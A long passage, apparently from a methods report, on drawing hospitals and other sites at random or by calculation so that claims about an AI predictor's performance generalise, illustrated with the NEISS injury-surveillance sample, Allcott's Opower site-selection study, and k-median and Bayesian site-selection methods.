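The draw supports no claim about hospitals that are not on the list, because they have no chance of selection. These include hospitals that open after the draw and hospitals in other countries. A team can cover new American hospitals with a small extra draw from each year's openings. To cover another country, it would need a separate draw from that country's list.

Later years are harder, because the values zᵢ can change, and shared vendors then matter again. An update to Epic's software could break the predictor in about 2,700 hospitals at once. A team that draws 100 hospitals in 2026 has sampled only one year, and drawing more hospitals that year would not add another.

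A random sample of hospitals can become outdated. For nine months in 1997, the managers of a federal injury survey ran an old sample of hospitals alongside a new one. Schroeder and Ault (2001), in *The NEISS Sample (Design and Implementation)*, report that the old sample gave an estimate of 9.3 million product injuries and the new one 8.4 million, which is 8.9% lower. They attribute the gap to changes at existing emergency departments, to new departments and to chance. An AI team could similarly retest its system in a new random sample each year. If the system meets its target in all of 29 randomly drawn hospitals, the team can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 90% of the hospitals on that year's list.

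### Sixty hospitals for training, forty for testing

Suppose the team splits its 100 hospitals by lot, trains on 60 and holds out 40. It then freezes the predictor and finds that all 40 meet the target. If the predictor meets the target in a share P of the hospitals not used for training, the chance of this result is at most P⁴⁰. At 95% confidence, the team can rule out any P for which that chance is below 5%:

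$$P^{40} \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \ge 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.928.$$

So at least 92.8% of hospitals meet the target. A team that always followed this procedure would make a false claim at most one time in 20.

The figure falls quickly if the predictor fails at some hospitals. With 39 successes out of 40 the team can claim 88.7%, and with 38 it can claim 85.1%. The figure also falls if the team tries several predictors on the same 40 hospitals. A team that tests three and keeps one that passes everywhere can claim only 90.3%, because each of the three had a chance to pass by luck. If the team retrains on all 100 hospitals afterwards, the new version is probably better, but the claim applies only to the version it tested.

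The team estimates each hospital's error rate from 400 labelled patients, so a hospital whose true rate is just over the 10% target could easily have a measured rate below it. The team can allow for this by setting a stricter pass mark. If it requires a measured rate of at most 7%, a hospital with a true rate above 10% has less than a 3% chance of passing, and the claim drops only from 92.8% to about 92.6%.

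Some of the 40 will share an owner or a vendor with some of the 60. They should stay in the test set if the system will be deployed across the country, because the country's other hospitals have the same ties to the training set. A team should remove them if it wants to know how the system will do under an owner the system has never seen.

### Other ways to draw

A simple random draw can miss small groups. If children's hospitals make up 1.4% of the list, a draw of 100 has about a one in four chance of including none. A stratified draw avoids this by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and drawing separately from each. A clustered draw picks whole health systems at random, which reduces the negotiation needed. A size-weighted draw gives each hospital a chance of selection proportional to the number of patients it treats.

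| Draw | Does it give i.i.d. domains? | Does a claim about hospitals need weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Very nearly | No |
| Stratified, same fraction of every group | No, since the number from each group is fixed | No |
| Stratified, different fractions | No, only very nearly within each group | Yes |
| Clustered, all hospitals in each system drawn | No | No, if every system has the same chance |
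| Size-weighted | Very nearly, but from a Q that favours large hospitals | Yes |

The 92.8% from the held-out test still holds if the sample is stratified with equal fractions. If the share of hospitals that meet the target is P₁ in one group and P₂ in another, the chance that every sampled hospital passes is a product of powers of P₁ and P₂. That product can't exceed P⁴⁰, where P is the overall share, because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

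Clustering can greatly weaken the test. If the 40 held-out hospitals come from four health systems, and the hospitals in a system always succeed or fail together, the team has only four independent draws. A perfect score then supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the model succeeds at only 47% or more of hospitals.

With a size-weighted draw, the team estimates the share of patients treated at hospitals that meet the target, rather than the share of hospitals that meet it. If all 40 hospitals pass, the team can say that this share is at least 92.8%, but the other 7.2% of patients could be spread over many small rural hospitals.

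When the chances of selection differ, each hospital's result needs a weight wᵢ equal to one divided by its chance. The estimated share of hospitals that meet the target is then

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The same correction applies to training. The quantile method gives each of n training hospitals a weight of 1/n in the estimated risk distribution. If the hospitals were drawn with unequal probabilities, each weight should be proportional to wᵢ instead, so that the α-quantile describes the country's hospitals rather than just the sample.

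### An existing sample of 100 hospitals

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that deals with dangerous products, has for decades used a random sample of hospitals to estimate how many people go to emergency departments with injuries from things like lawn mowers and toys. The program is called the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). According to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*, a coordinator at each hospital reads all of the day's emergency records, selects the relevant injuries, codes the product, diagnosis and body part, and adds a short narrative. In machine-learning terms, each hospital is a domain, and the coordinators label data in a probability sample of domains.

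Part B of CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* describes the current sample design. The sampling frame is the American Hospital Association's list for 2020, which had 4,723 eligible emergency departments. CPSC put children's hospitals in one group and divided the rest into four groups by number of emergency visits. Part A gives the number of hospitals reporting in 2024.

| Group | Visits a year | On the frame | Selected | Chance of selection | Weight | Reporting in 2024 |
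|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 33,280 | 2,984 | 43 | 1.4% | 69 | 31 |
| Medium | 33,281 to 56,995 | 860 | 26 | 3.0% | 33 | 18 |
| Large | 56,996 to 92,195 | 528 | 12 | 2.3% | 44 | 10 |
| Very large | 92,196 or more | 286 | 11 | 3.8% | 26 | 10 |
| Children's | Any | 65 | 8 | 12.3% | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 4,723 | 100 | | | 77 |

A children's hospital was more than eight times as likely to be selected as a small hospital, so an AI team that used this sample without weights would get wrong answers. Suppose a predictor fails in half of the small hospitals and nowhere else. It would fail in about 21 or 22 of the 100 selected hospitals, but in 31.6% of the hospitals on the frame. Unequal weights also reduce precision. By a common approximation, the 100 hospitals give about as much precision as 84 equally weighted ones, and the 77 that report give about as much as 61.

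The weights change over time. For hospital i in group h, CPSC uses

$$w_{hi} = \frac{N_h}{n_h}\times\frac{n'_h}{r_h}\times R_h.$$

Here N is the number of hospitals on the frame, n the number selected, n′ the number of those still eligible, and r the number that report in a given month. R corrects for changes in the total number of emergency visits, which CPSC takes from a new list every year. With 31 of 43 small hospitals reporting, each reporting hospital represents about 96 hospitals instead of 69, before the correction by R.

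Mergers need their own correction. If two hospitals in the same group merge and pool their records, drawing either one would have brought the merged hospital into the sample. Schroeder and Ault give its chance of selection as

$$\frac{n(2N-n-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

which for two small hospitals is 2.9%, about double the chance of one. The merged hospital therefore gets about half the usual weight. A team that collects training data over several years would need this formula too.

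NEISS also shows that more patients add little precision when the number of hospitals is fixed. Its 2023 estimate for heating, cooling and ventilation equipment had a standard error of 7% with 2,913 cases, while its estimate for home furnishings had a standard error of 9% with 80,388 cases. If those 80,388 cases were independent draws, the error would be well below 1%.

Recruiting hospitals is slow. CPSC drew its current sample in 2021, using a method that keeps as many existing hospitals as possible without distorting the chances of selection. The current sample did not have as many reporting hospitals as the previous one until 2024, when each had 77. Sixty-nine hospitals belonged to both samples, a head start that an AI team starting from nothing would not have.

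CPSC (2026) announced in July that a remodelled system, NEISS-R, would replace NEISS by early 2027 and use electronic records instead of manual coding. At the time of the announcement, NEISS had shrunk to about 70 hospitals and had none in 14 states. NEISS-R is to cover all 50 states. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports a target of 100 hospitals, all connected to TEFCA, a federal network for exchanging health data.

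Covering more states is less of an improvement than it looks, because missing states are not in themselves a sign of bias. A random draw of 100 hospitals misses a state with 1% of the country's hospitals 37% of the time. The TEFCA rule is a bigger concern, because hospitals outside the network can't be selected and may well differ in their software and staffing. In its announcement, CPSC promises a more balanced sample but doesn't say how it will choose the hospitals. If it picks them for their location and their network connection, NEISS-R will be a convenience sample despite its wider geographic coverage.

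### When hospitals refuse

A team that draws hospitals at random can't make them take part. Suppose it invites 100, 60 accept, and the predictor meets its target in 54 of those. The success rate is 90% among the hospitals that took part, but nobody knows what would have happened in the other 40. The data are equally consistent with a share of 54% among all 100, if the predictor would fail in all 40, and 94%, if it would succeed in all of them. Extending the claim from these 100 hospitals to the whole list they were drawn from adds sampling error, which widens the range to roughly 45% to 97%.

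The 90% figure is right only if the hospitals that decline resemble those that take part. CPSC makes that assumption within each size group when it raises the weights of the hospitals that report. Participation clearly depends on size. In 2024, 28 of the 31 places for large, very large and children's hospitals were filled, but only 49 of the 69 for small and medium ones. Weighting by group corrects for that difference but not for differences within a group, for example if the small hospitals that decline are the ones with no spare staff and the messiest records. If a predictor met its target in all 77 reporting hospitals, the weighted share of hospitals where it meets the target could still be as low as 74%, before any allowance for sampling error.

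Replacement hospitals restore the sample's size but provide no data on the hospitals that refused. In the 1997 sample, CPSC's recruiters turned to a preselected alternate only after repeated attempts to persuade the original hospital, and tried the original again if the alternate later dropped out. Under the current rules, CPSC approaches the nearest hospital in the same size group, then the next nearest, until one agrees. A nearby hospital of similar size is a sensible substitute, but it differs from the original in having agreed to take part. In the example, 40 replacements would bring the sample back to 100, but the range for the original 100 would still be 54% to 94%.

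The team can learn more by putting extra effort into a few of the hospitals that refused. It could pick ten of the 40 at random and offer them a much larger payment, or send its own staff to do the work. If all ten then take part and eight meet the target, the best estimate is that 80% of the refusers, or 32 hospitals, would meet it. Adding these to the 54 participating hospitals that met the target gives an estimate of 86% for the original 100. This estimate is still rough because it relies on only ten refusers, but it no longer depends on an assumption about why hospitals refuse.

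Olsen offers a cheaper remedy for studies that recruit volunteers. Researchers find out what share of the target population certain types of site make up, then cap each type at slightly above its share. With a margin of five percentage points, a sample of 100 hospitals could include at most 48 that use Epic and at most 35 outside any health system. Olsen presents the caps as an addition to any sampling method. They prevent a sample made up mostly of one vendor's customers, but they can't balance characteristics that nobody measured.

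Several hospitals can also refuse at once. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026), in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*, found that CPSC had sought NEISS-R data from some of the country's biggest health systems, and that its contractor called participation mandatory. By August, according to Route Fifty, the agency's acting chairman was calling it voluntary, and a spokesperson said only a small number of hospitals had declined. If one system's lawyers decide for all its hospitals, one refusal can remove several from the sample, and those hospitals probably share software and protocols. A team should therefore record the owner of each hospital that refuses.

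### Paying for labels and protecting patients

CPSC pays its participating hospitals. The Federal Register (2025) puts the cost at $6.9 million a year, or $60 for each hour of work. Coders read about 4.5 million charts at 30 seconds each and enter 1.15 million of them at two minutes each. The yearly cost ranges from $3,000 at a small rural hospital to $550,000 at the largest metropolitan one.

An AI project could cost much less, since it doesn't need every patient. At the same speed and wage, labelling 3,000 patients in each of 60 training hospitals would cost about $450,000, and labelling 400 in each of 40 held-out hospitals about $40,000. If the labels were harder, and each took a specialist 20 minutes at $200 an hour, the held-out test alone would cost about $1.1 million. In that case the team should reduce the number of patients per hospital before the number of hospitals. Labelling 200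 patients in each held-out hospital would halve the cost of the test but require a stricter pass mark.

An AI system could also produce the labels to save money. This is risky in a test, because the labelling system and the system under test may make the same mistakes. People could check a random sample of charts from every hospital to find out how inaccurate the automatic labels are and whether they are worse in some hospitals than others.

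Privacy has caused the most trouble for NEISS-R. The old system used names and addresses only in the cases that CPSC followed up, which were less than 1% of the total. Under the new one, a contractor, KONZA Health, would screen identifiable records and pass on only what the agency needs. The American Hospital Association urged CPSC to limit its requests to data that injury tracking requires. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) in September, lawmakers called on the agency to suspend the programme. Federal privacy law does let hospitals send data to a public health authority such as CPSC without asking patients. A private AI developer is not such an authority and would need another legal basis, such as records with the identifying details removed.

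A simpler option for the held-out hospitals is to send each one the frozen predictor. The hospital runs it on its own labelled patients and reports how many it tested and how many errors it found, so no patient records leave the hospital. Training without sharing records is harder to arrange, but hospitals can do it by exchanging updates to a shared model's parameters. In either case, the team should keep a code for each hospital's owner and vendor, because eICU's users can't study ownership without one.

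### AI on a random sample of hospitals

It is unclear whether anyone has carried out all four steps of the proposal, but CPSC's plans come close to part of it. Mondaq's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan* describes a pilot in which AI would classify electronic health records for the new system. Route Fifty reports that the agency also plans to use AI to check data quality and spot emerging hazards. To turn the pilot into a test of the proposal, CPSC would have to compare the AI's codes with those of its human coordinators at each hospital, and publish the weighted share of hospitals where the AI meets a fixed target.

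The old system would be better for this, because its hospitals were drawn from a known sampling frame with known probabilities, and people have already labelled their records. An outside team could also use the public files, which cover 20 years of injuries, if it can tell which hospital each record came from. It could train a model on some hospitals to predict the product code from the narrative, then test it on the rest. This test would be inexpensive but easier than the real task, because the coordinator who chose the code also wrote the narrative. A system for real use would have to read the original charts, which vary more between hospitals. CPSC could run a test on those charts during the changeover if it kept its manual coders working alongside the AI for a year, much as it ran its old and new samples together in 2024.

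## The Opower trials: when the first sites are not typical

A random draw of hospitals is slow and expensive, so most teams begin with hospitals willing to work with them. Measuring the error this causes requires results from sites that joined early and from many that joined later. Energy saving is one of the few fields that have both. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied Opower, a company that works with electricity utilities to send their customers letters about their energy use.

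Each letter has a bar graph comparing the household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, along with tips on using less. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had started 111 trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households. A site is a group of one utility's customers who entered a trial together, so a utility can have several. Within each trial, households were randomly assigned to receive letters or not, so the difference in electricity use between the two groups is a sound estimate of the letters' effect at that site, but the sites themselves were not chosen at random.

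Site-selection bias occurs when a site's chance of taking part is related to the result there. The average result among participating sites then differs systematically from the average in the target population, even if every trial is flawless.

### Predicting 101 trials from ten

Allcott had detailed data on 508,295 households at the first ten sites and summary results for the other 101. Allcott tested whether data from the first ten could predict the average saving at the later sites. This looked easy because the ten sites were spread across the country, the letters had much the same design everywhere, and the data included 12 household and neighbourhood characteristics that might affect savings.

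Allcott made the prediction in two ways. Linear adjustment estimates how savings vary with each household characteristic, then shifts the average savings to reflect the later households' characteristics. Re-weighting gives more weight to early households that resemble the later ones.

| | Electricity saved in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by linear adjustment | 1.92% |
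| Later 101 sites, predicted by re-weighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points. If every large utility in the country sent the letters, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $920 million and $560 million.

Linear adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and the later sites had more of them, so the adjustment raised the predicted saving although the actual saving was lower. The share of such homes at the later sites is 36% in Allcott's text, against 12% at the early sites, but 28% in the accompanying table. The published prediction matches 36%, and using 28% would give about 1.84%, which is still far too high. The predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the measured results.

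Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Allcott's standard error for the first ten sites covers only the variation between households, which makes the gap look more certain than it is. Savings also varied between sites, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points across all 111. Allowing for that, the gap of 0.41 points is still roughly 2.7 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the first ten sites had been a random draw. Savings also kept falling as the programme grew, by about 0.17 points for each year later that a site started. The 46 sites that started after January 2012 averaged only 1.05%.

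### Which utilities joined first

Opower's founders started with people they knew, called other utilities that might be interested, and went ahead with any that agreed. They had to approach 50 to 100 utilities to get the first ten. A research team looking for partner hospitals would probably do much the same.

The utilities that joined early tended to be in richer and more environmentally minded areas. States with such populations are more likely to require utilities to run conservation programmes, and utility managers there may care more about conservation anyway. Customers in these areas also responded more strongly to the letters, so the same local attitudes made a utility more likely to join and made the letters work better.

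Ownership also made the early sites unrepresentative, because investor-owned utilities mostly waited until trials elsewhere had succeeded and states had tightened their conservation rules. Other things being equal, the letters saved about 0.5 points less at these utilities than at cooperatives and other non-profits, perhaps because customers of investor-owned utilities pay less attention to what the utility sends them. By 2013 investor-owned utilities were overrepresented instead. They made up 74% of Opower's partners but only 19% of the country's 882 large utilities, so the partners' mix of ownership now made their average saving too low an estimate for the whole country.

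Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who have more electricity to save, and added other customers later. Each new site at the same utility saved about 0.09 points less than the one before. Differences in average electricity use account for about a third of that decline.

Only the choice of heavy users was a deliberate attempt to find people who would respond well. Otherwise, neither Opower nor the early utilities had much idea where the letters would work best. As Allcott points out, starting with responsive customers is sensible for a company that can't serve everyone at once. It causes problems only when someone uses the early results to forecast later ones.

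### Why household data did not close the gap

The households at the first ten sites lived in neighbourhoods with an average income of $73,800, compared with $59,300 at the later sites. Despite this difference, Allcott's procedure dropped neighbourhood income from the adjustment, because within the first ten sites it didn't predict savings once the other characteristics were taken into account. The final adjustment used only electric heating, the presence of a swimming pool, floor area and energy use relative to the neighbours.

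Comparing utilities gave a different result. Savings were larger at those with richer and more environmentally minded customers. A pattern between sites can even be reversed within individual sites. For example, savings were larger at utilities in more Democratic areas, but within the first ten sites, households in more Democratic neighbourhoods often saved less.

Some causes don't vary within a site. Every household at a site has the same utility with the same owner, so half a million households provide only ten observations of how ownership affects savings. Of the 101 later sites, 61 belonged to utilities whose characteristics fell outside the range covered by the first ten.

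Even with results from all 111 sites, the utilities' characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in savings over time. Nobody knows what caused the rest, so Allcott doubts that 111 trials are enough for an unbiased national forecast. The average from the first ten sites implies national savings of $2.3 billion in the first year. The average from all 111 implies $1.8 billion, or $1.45 billion after adjusting for the utilities' characteristics.

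### Why more sites of the same kind don't help

Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2013), in *External Validity in Policy Evaluations that Choose Sites Purposively*, trace the bias to a correlation between a site's chance of inclusion and its result. Let θᵢ be the result at site i and πᵢ its chance of taking part. In a large sample, the average among participating sites differs from the average over all sites by

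$$B = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi, \theta)}{\bar\pi},$$

where π̄ is the average chance of taking part. For example, suppose half of all sites save 2% and the other half save 1%, so the true average is 1.5%. If the better sites are three times as likely to join, the participating sites average 1.75%. Recruiting twice as many sites in the same way doubles every πᵢ, which doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction and leaves B at 0.25 points.

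Now let n be the number of participating sites, τ² the variance of the results between them, and μ the true average over all sites. If the participating sites are independent of each other, the expected squared error of their average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar\theta_n - \mu)^2\big] = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + B^2.$$

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. The Opower results suggest a τ of 0.45 points and a B of 0.41. With these values, the typical error, meaning the square root of this expression, is 0.43 points with ten sites and 0.41 with 100. With random selection, B is zero, and the typical error is 0.32 points with two sites and 0.14 with ten. Two randomly drawn sites would therefore give a better estimate than 100 sites recruited like Opower's first ten.

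Opower's recruitment changed as it grew, so later sites corrected some of the early bias. Allcott tested how quickly this happened by treating all 111 sites as the target population and comparing the average effect at the first n sites to join with the average at n sites picked at random. The error from the actual joining order came close to that from random selection only when 10 to 30 sites were left to add. Adjusting for utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. With more sites it helped a good deal, but random selection was still more accurate.

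### Lenders, hospitals and school districts

Allcott also checked whether research partners are typical in two other fields. In microfinance, which provides small loans to poor borrowers, 35 of 1,903 institutions had worked with researchers on randomised trials. These 35 institutions had an average of 850,000 borrowers, compared with 50,000 for the others, and differed significantly from them on six of the eight characteristics examined.

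Among 4,653 American hospitals, those that had hosted a drug trial had 238 more beds on average than those that hadn't. They were more often in cities, used electronic records more, and had lower death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. But they also had more hospital-acquired conditions and worse scores for communicating with patients. These comparisons show that hospitals that host trials are unusual, but they don't measure how far a trial's result would be off at other hospitals.

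Surgery on the carotid artery in the neck provides more direct evidence. In the 1990s, two large trials of the operation accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Its use nearly doubled after the trials found it effective, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part. Vaganay (2016), in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, reports that one carotid trial turned away 40% of the surgeons who applied. A later review of 46 published series of patients found a death rate from the operation eight times as high as in that trial.

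In education the bias went the other way. Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016), in *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, looked at how pupils did under Reading First, a federal reading programme, in the school districts that had taken part in 11 studies. A study of Reading First in those districts would have underestimated its effect by 0.10 standard deviations. That is large for this field, where Tanner, in *External Validity in U.S. Education Research*, found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations across trials. Orr, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Methods to Reduce the External Validity Bias*, liken the error to that of a fairly naive analysis without random assignment. The districts that researchers recruit tend to be larger, more urban and poorer than average, as Olsen notes, and Reading First evidently did less for them.

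Tanner also found that when researchers repeated a trial, the effect was smaller the second time, by an average of about 0.10 standard deviations. Site selection may be part of the reason, but later trials would tend to show smaller effects even at identical sites, because researchers are more likely to repeat trials with promising results, and some of those results were lucky.

Vaganay examined 68 evaluations of employment pilots in England. Officials chose some districts, including those with heavy caseloads, much more often than others, but they did not favour districts where a programme was likely to look good. A collector therefore can't simply mark results down on the assumption that volunteer sites always inflate them.

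Random selection seems to help even when a large share of the selected sites decline. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Site Selection When Participation is Voluntary* (2019) describes simulations of this case, in which random selection gave less biased estimates than hand-picking sites.

### From energy savings to error rates

The formula for B applies to any quantity defined for each site, including a predictor's risk. If θᵢ is a fixed predictor's error rate in hospital i, B is the bias in its average error rate. If θᵢ instead records whether the predictor meets its target there, B is the bias in the share of hospitals where it does. A team that tests only in volunteer hospitals can't remove either bias by adding more of them.

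We can't use the 0.41-point error in electricity savings to predict the size or direction of the bias in other settings, such as in a diagnostic model's measured error rate. Hospitals with tidy records may join early, and the model may also work better on their data, which would make its measured error too low. Research hospitals may also join early, but they treat more complicated patients, which could make the measured error too high.

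The effect of Opower's letters at a site doesn't depend on which other sites take part, but a predictor's risk depends on which hospitals it was trained on. Biased recruitment can therefore fit the predictor to unusual hospitals and also lead to it being tested in similar ones, where the problem doesn't show.

Additional volunteers can improve a predictor even when they can't fix the estimate of its performance. Suppose rural hospitals make up 20% of the target population but only 2% of volunteers, and a model fails in all of them. The measured failure rate will be about 2% however many volunteers the team tests. But training on 1,000 volunteers instead of 100 gives the team about 20 rural hospitals to learn from instead of two, and a training rule that reduces the worst error will use them. If the team knows the true rural share, it can also correct the measured failure rate by weighting.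 Both improvements require at least some rural hospitals to volunteer.

Opower's results are also a warning to teams that assume covariate shift. Allcott's adjustments relied on a similar assumption, that households with the same characteristics would save the same amount of energy, on average, at early and late sites. Assuming covariate shift may be safer in medicine, because a scan probably contains more information about a disease than floor area does about a family's willingness to save energy.

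Adding more sites can do more harm than good if it makes the measurements much less reliable. When Allcott estimated savings at the first ten sites by comparing electricity use before and after the letters, without the randomly chosen control group, he got 2.92% instead of 1.67%. That error is two to three times as large as the errors in the predictions for later sites. For a hospital project, the equivalent mistake would be to recruit many more hospitals by accepting unreliable labels.

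A team that has to start with volunteers can at least look for the trend Allcott found. It should record when each hospital joined, freeze the predictor, and test it in hospitals not used in training. If the error rate is higher in hospitals that joined later, it is probably higher still in those that haven't joined. A flat trend is only weak reassurance, because the hospitals that never volunteer may differ from both the early and the late ones.

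## Choosing sites by calculation instead of by lot

Opower's first ten sites were the ones whose managers agreed to take part. A team that can afford only a few hospitals can use what it already knows about every hospital on its list, such as size, location and software, to work out which few would be most informative, instead of relying on volunteers or choosing at random. This is a form of purposive sampling, which means any deliberate choice of sites.

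Researchers disagree about whether choosing sites by calculation beats a random draw. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, argue that random sampling is not usually workable when researchers will study only a few cases in depth. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, describe a widespread view among experimenters that results generalise best from randomly chosen sites, but argue for calculation instead. Most of this work concerns experiments that measure the effect of a policy, so it needs some adapting before it applies to predictors.

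### The k-median rule

The k-median problem comes from operations research. A firm can open k warehouses and wants the total distance from its customers to their nearest warehouse to be as small as possible. Montiel Olea and colleagues put the sites to be visited in place of the warehouses, and the sites where the policy may later apply in place of the customers. The rule has four steps:

1. Record the features of every site and put them on a common scale.
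2. For each pair of sites i and j, set a distance C that limits how far their results can differ, so that |τᵢ − τⱼ| ≤ Cᵢⱼ, where τ is the effect at a site.
3. For each possible set S of k sites, match every site to the nearest member of S and add up the distances.
4. Visit the set with the smallest total:

$$\min_{S:\,|S|\le k}\;\sum_{j}\,\min_{i\in S} C_{ij}.$$

Suppose six hospitals lie at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on one feature, such as the share of their patients who live in the countryside, and a team may visit two. The rule picks the hospitals at 1 and 9. Each of the other four is one unit from the nearest visited hospital, so the total distance is 4. If the team picks two hospitals at random, both fall in the same cluster (0 to 2 or 8 to 10) for 6 of the 15 possible pairs (40%), and the total distance is then at least 22. The average over all 15 pairs is 12.4.

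The total distance matters because it determines the worst-case loss from the policy decisions made after the visits. If the nearest visited site shows no effect, the effect at an unvisited site could be anything from −C to +C. Adopting the policy there could do harm of up to C, and rejecting it could forgo a benefit of up to C. Adopting it for a random half of the population limits the loss to C/2 either way. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss, averaged over sites, is half the average distance, so the k-median choice minimises this loss among all fixed choices of sites.

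The proof requires every distance C to exceed about 1.25 times the largest standard error of the estimates. When sites differ that much, the best decision for an unvisited site uses only its nearest visited neighbour, because averaging in a more distant site would add more bias than it removes noise. If all sites had the same effect, the team should go wherever it can measure most precisely.

Computation is rarely an obstacle. There are 1.1 billion ways to choose ten sites from 41. Checking them one by one took about five hours, but an integer-programming solver found the best set in under a second. The rule can also help decide how many sites to visit. For the six hospitals, the total distance falls from 24 with one visit to 4 with two and 3 with three, so a third visit would be worth making only if it were very cheap.

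### Choosing sites that could change a decision

The k-median rule ignores any existing beliefs about where a policy will work. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, use those beliefs in a Bayesian method, which treats site selection as one step in a longer decision:

1. The planner observes the features of every site.
2. The planner chooses a set of sites, S, for experiments.
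3. Each experiment gives a noisy estimate of the effect at its site.
4. The planner decides, for every site on the list, whether to introduce the programme.
5. A welfare function W scores the result.

The planner works backwards from the last step. For each possible S, the calculation averages over the estimates that might come back, assumes the best decisions T given those estimates, and finds the expected welfare:

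$$\max_{S}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}\big[W(\tau,T)\,\big|\,\hat\tau_S\big]\Big].$$

This requires a prior, a probability distribution for the effects at all sites together.

Suppose a hospital gains one unit from a diagnostic model that works and loses one from a model that doesn't, and that hospitals in the same cluster always get the same result. The team is 95% sure that the model works in the three hospitals around 1, but only 50% sure about the three around 9. A visit to the first cluster has a 5% chance of preventing a loss of three units, so it is worth 0.15. A visit to the second has a 50% chance of preventing the same loss, so it is worth 1.5. With only one visit, the k-median rule favours neither cluster, because the hospitals at 2 and 8 tie.

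Gechter and colleagues applied the method to mobile money in South Asia. An earlier experiment in Bangladesh had trained poor rural families, and their relatives working in the capital, to transfer money by phone. The training increased the money sent home and reduced rural poverty, but the experiment covered only one migration corridor (a home district paired with a destination). Gechter and colleagues needed to choose further corridors for testing from hundreds in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan.

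One prior was based on the idea that the programme has similar effects in similar corridors. Another came from an economic model of how migrants decide what to send, fitted to the earlier experiment. A third mixed the two in case the economic model was wrong. The best sites were fairly central, and the programme's value there was uncertain. Testing where the programme looked most promising, and then assuming that the result held everywhere, could leave people worse off than running no new experiment.

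Random selection also did badly. An experiment in one randomly chosen corridor brought almost no gain in welfare, and adding more random corridors still left welfare well below the optimum. However, the two methods also used different decision rules. The planner averaged the results from random sites and introduced the programme either everywhere or nowhere, but made a separate decision for each corridor when using sites chosen by calculation. Some of the loss therefore comes from the cruder decision rule, and a fairer test would have used the prior to interpret the results from random sites too. The size of the loss also depends on the prior, because nobody has measured the programme's effect in all those corridors.

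### Matching each site with a blend of others

A third method, Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling, matches each unvisited site to a weighted average of visited ones. Bouyamourn (2025), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, explains how it works. For every possible set of sites, the algorithm looks for weights that reproduce the features x of each unvisited site j as closely as possible:

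$$x_j \approx \sum_{i\in S} w_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0, \quad \sum_{i\in S} w_{ij}=1.$$

It then selects the set with the closest matches overall, with a penalty for using outlying sites. After the experiments, the same weights turn the visited sites' results into predictions for the others.

Without the penalty, this method would choose the hospitals at 0 and 10, because every other hospital is an exact blend of those two. The hospital at 2, for instance, is a blend of 80% of the one at 0 and 20% of the one at 10. If error rates rise linearly with the feature, the blends predict them perfectly, while matching each hospital to the nearer of 1 and 9 is slightly off at four hospitals. But if error rates are 5% throughout the lower cluster and 15% throughout the upper one, nearest-neighbour matching is perfect, and the blend predicts 7% for the hospital at 2 instead of 5%.

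The methods' choices can differ just as much on real data. Montiel Olea and colleagues compared them on 41 Bangladeshi corridors with 13 features. With one site to choose, the k-median rule and synthetic purposive sampling both picked Dhaka-Pabna, and the Bayesian method picked Dhaka-Noakhali. With two sites to choose, the three methods picked six different corridors in total. The Bayesian pair ranked 455th of the 820 possible pairs by the k-median criterion, although its total distance was only 17% above the minimum. A second comparison involved choosing six of 15 European countries for a survey experiment on immigration. The k-median rule and synthetic purposive sampling both picked Switzerland and Denmark, but their other four choices were different.

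Even a single method can give different sets of sites, depending on how much weight the researcher gives each feature in the distance. Montiel Olea and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obviously best way to set these weights and that the k-median choice is sensitive to them.

### The case for drawing lots

Drawing sites at random doesn't require knowing which features matter. Suppose the feature in the six-hospital example turns out to be irrelevant, and a model's error rate depends instead on an old version of the records software, which only the hospitals at 1 and 9 still use. The error rate is 20% in those two and 5% in the other four, so the true average is 10%. The k-median team visits 1 and 9 and reports 20%. It would choose the same two hospitals every time, and nothing in its data would reveal the mistake. A random pair gives 5%, 12.5% or 20%, and the average over all possible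 pairs is 10%.

Drawing sites by lot also supports a probability statement about the whole list, which choosing them deliberately does not, but the statement is weak when few sites are drawn. If a model meets its target in two hospitals drawn at random from a long list, the team can be 95% confident only that it does so in at least 22% of the hospitals on the list. Six successes out of six raise the figure to 61%, and ten out of ten raise it to 74%. With the six-hospital list, two successes don't establish that the model works in any of the other four, because a model that works in only two of the six would still pass both tests one time in 15.

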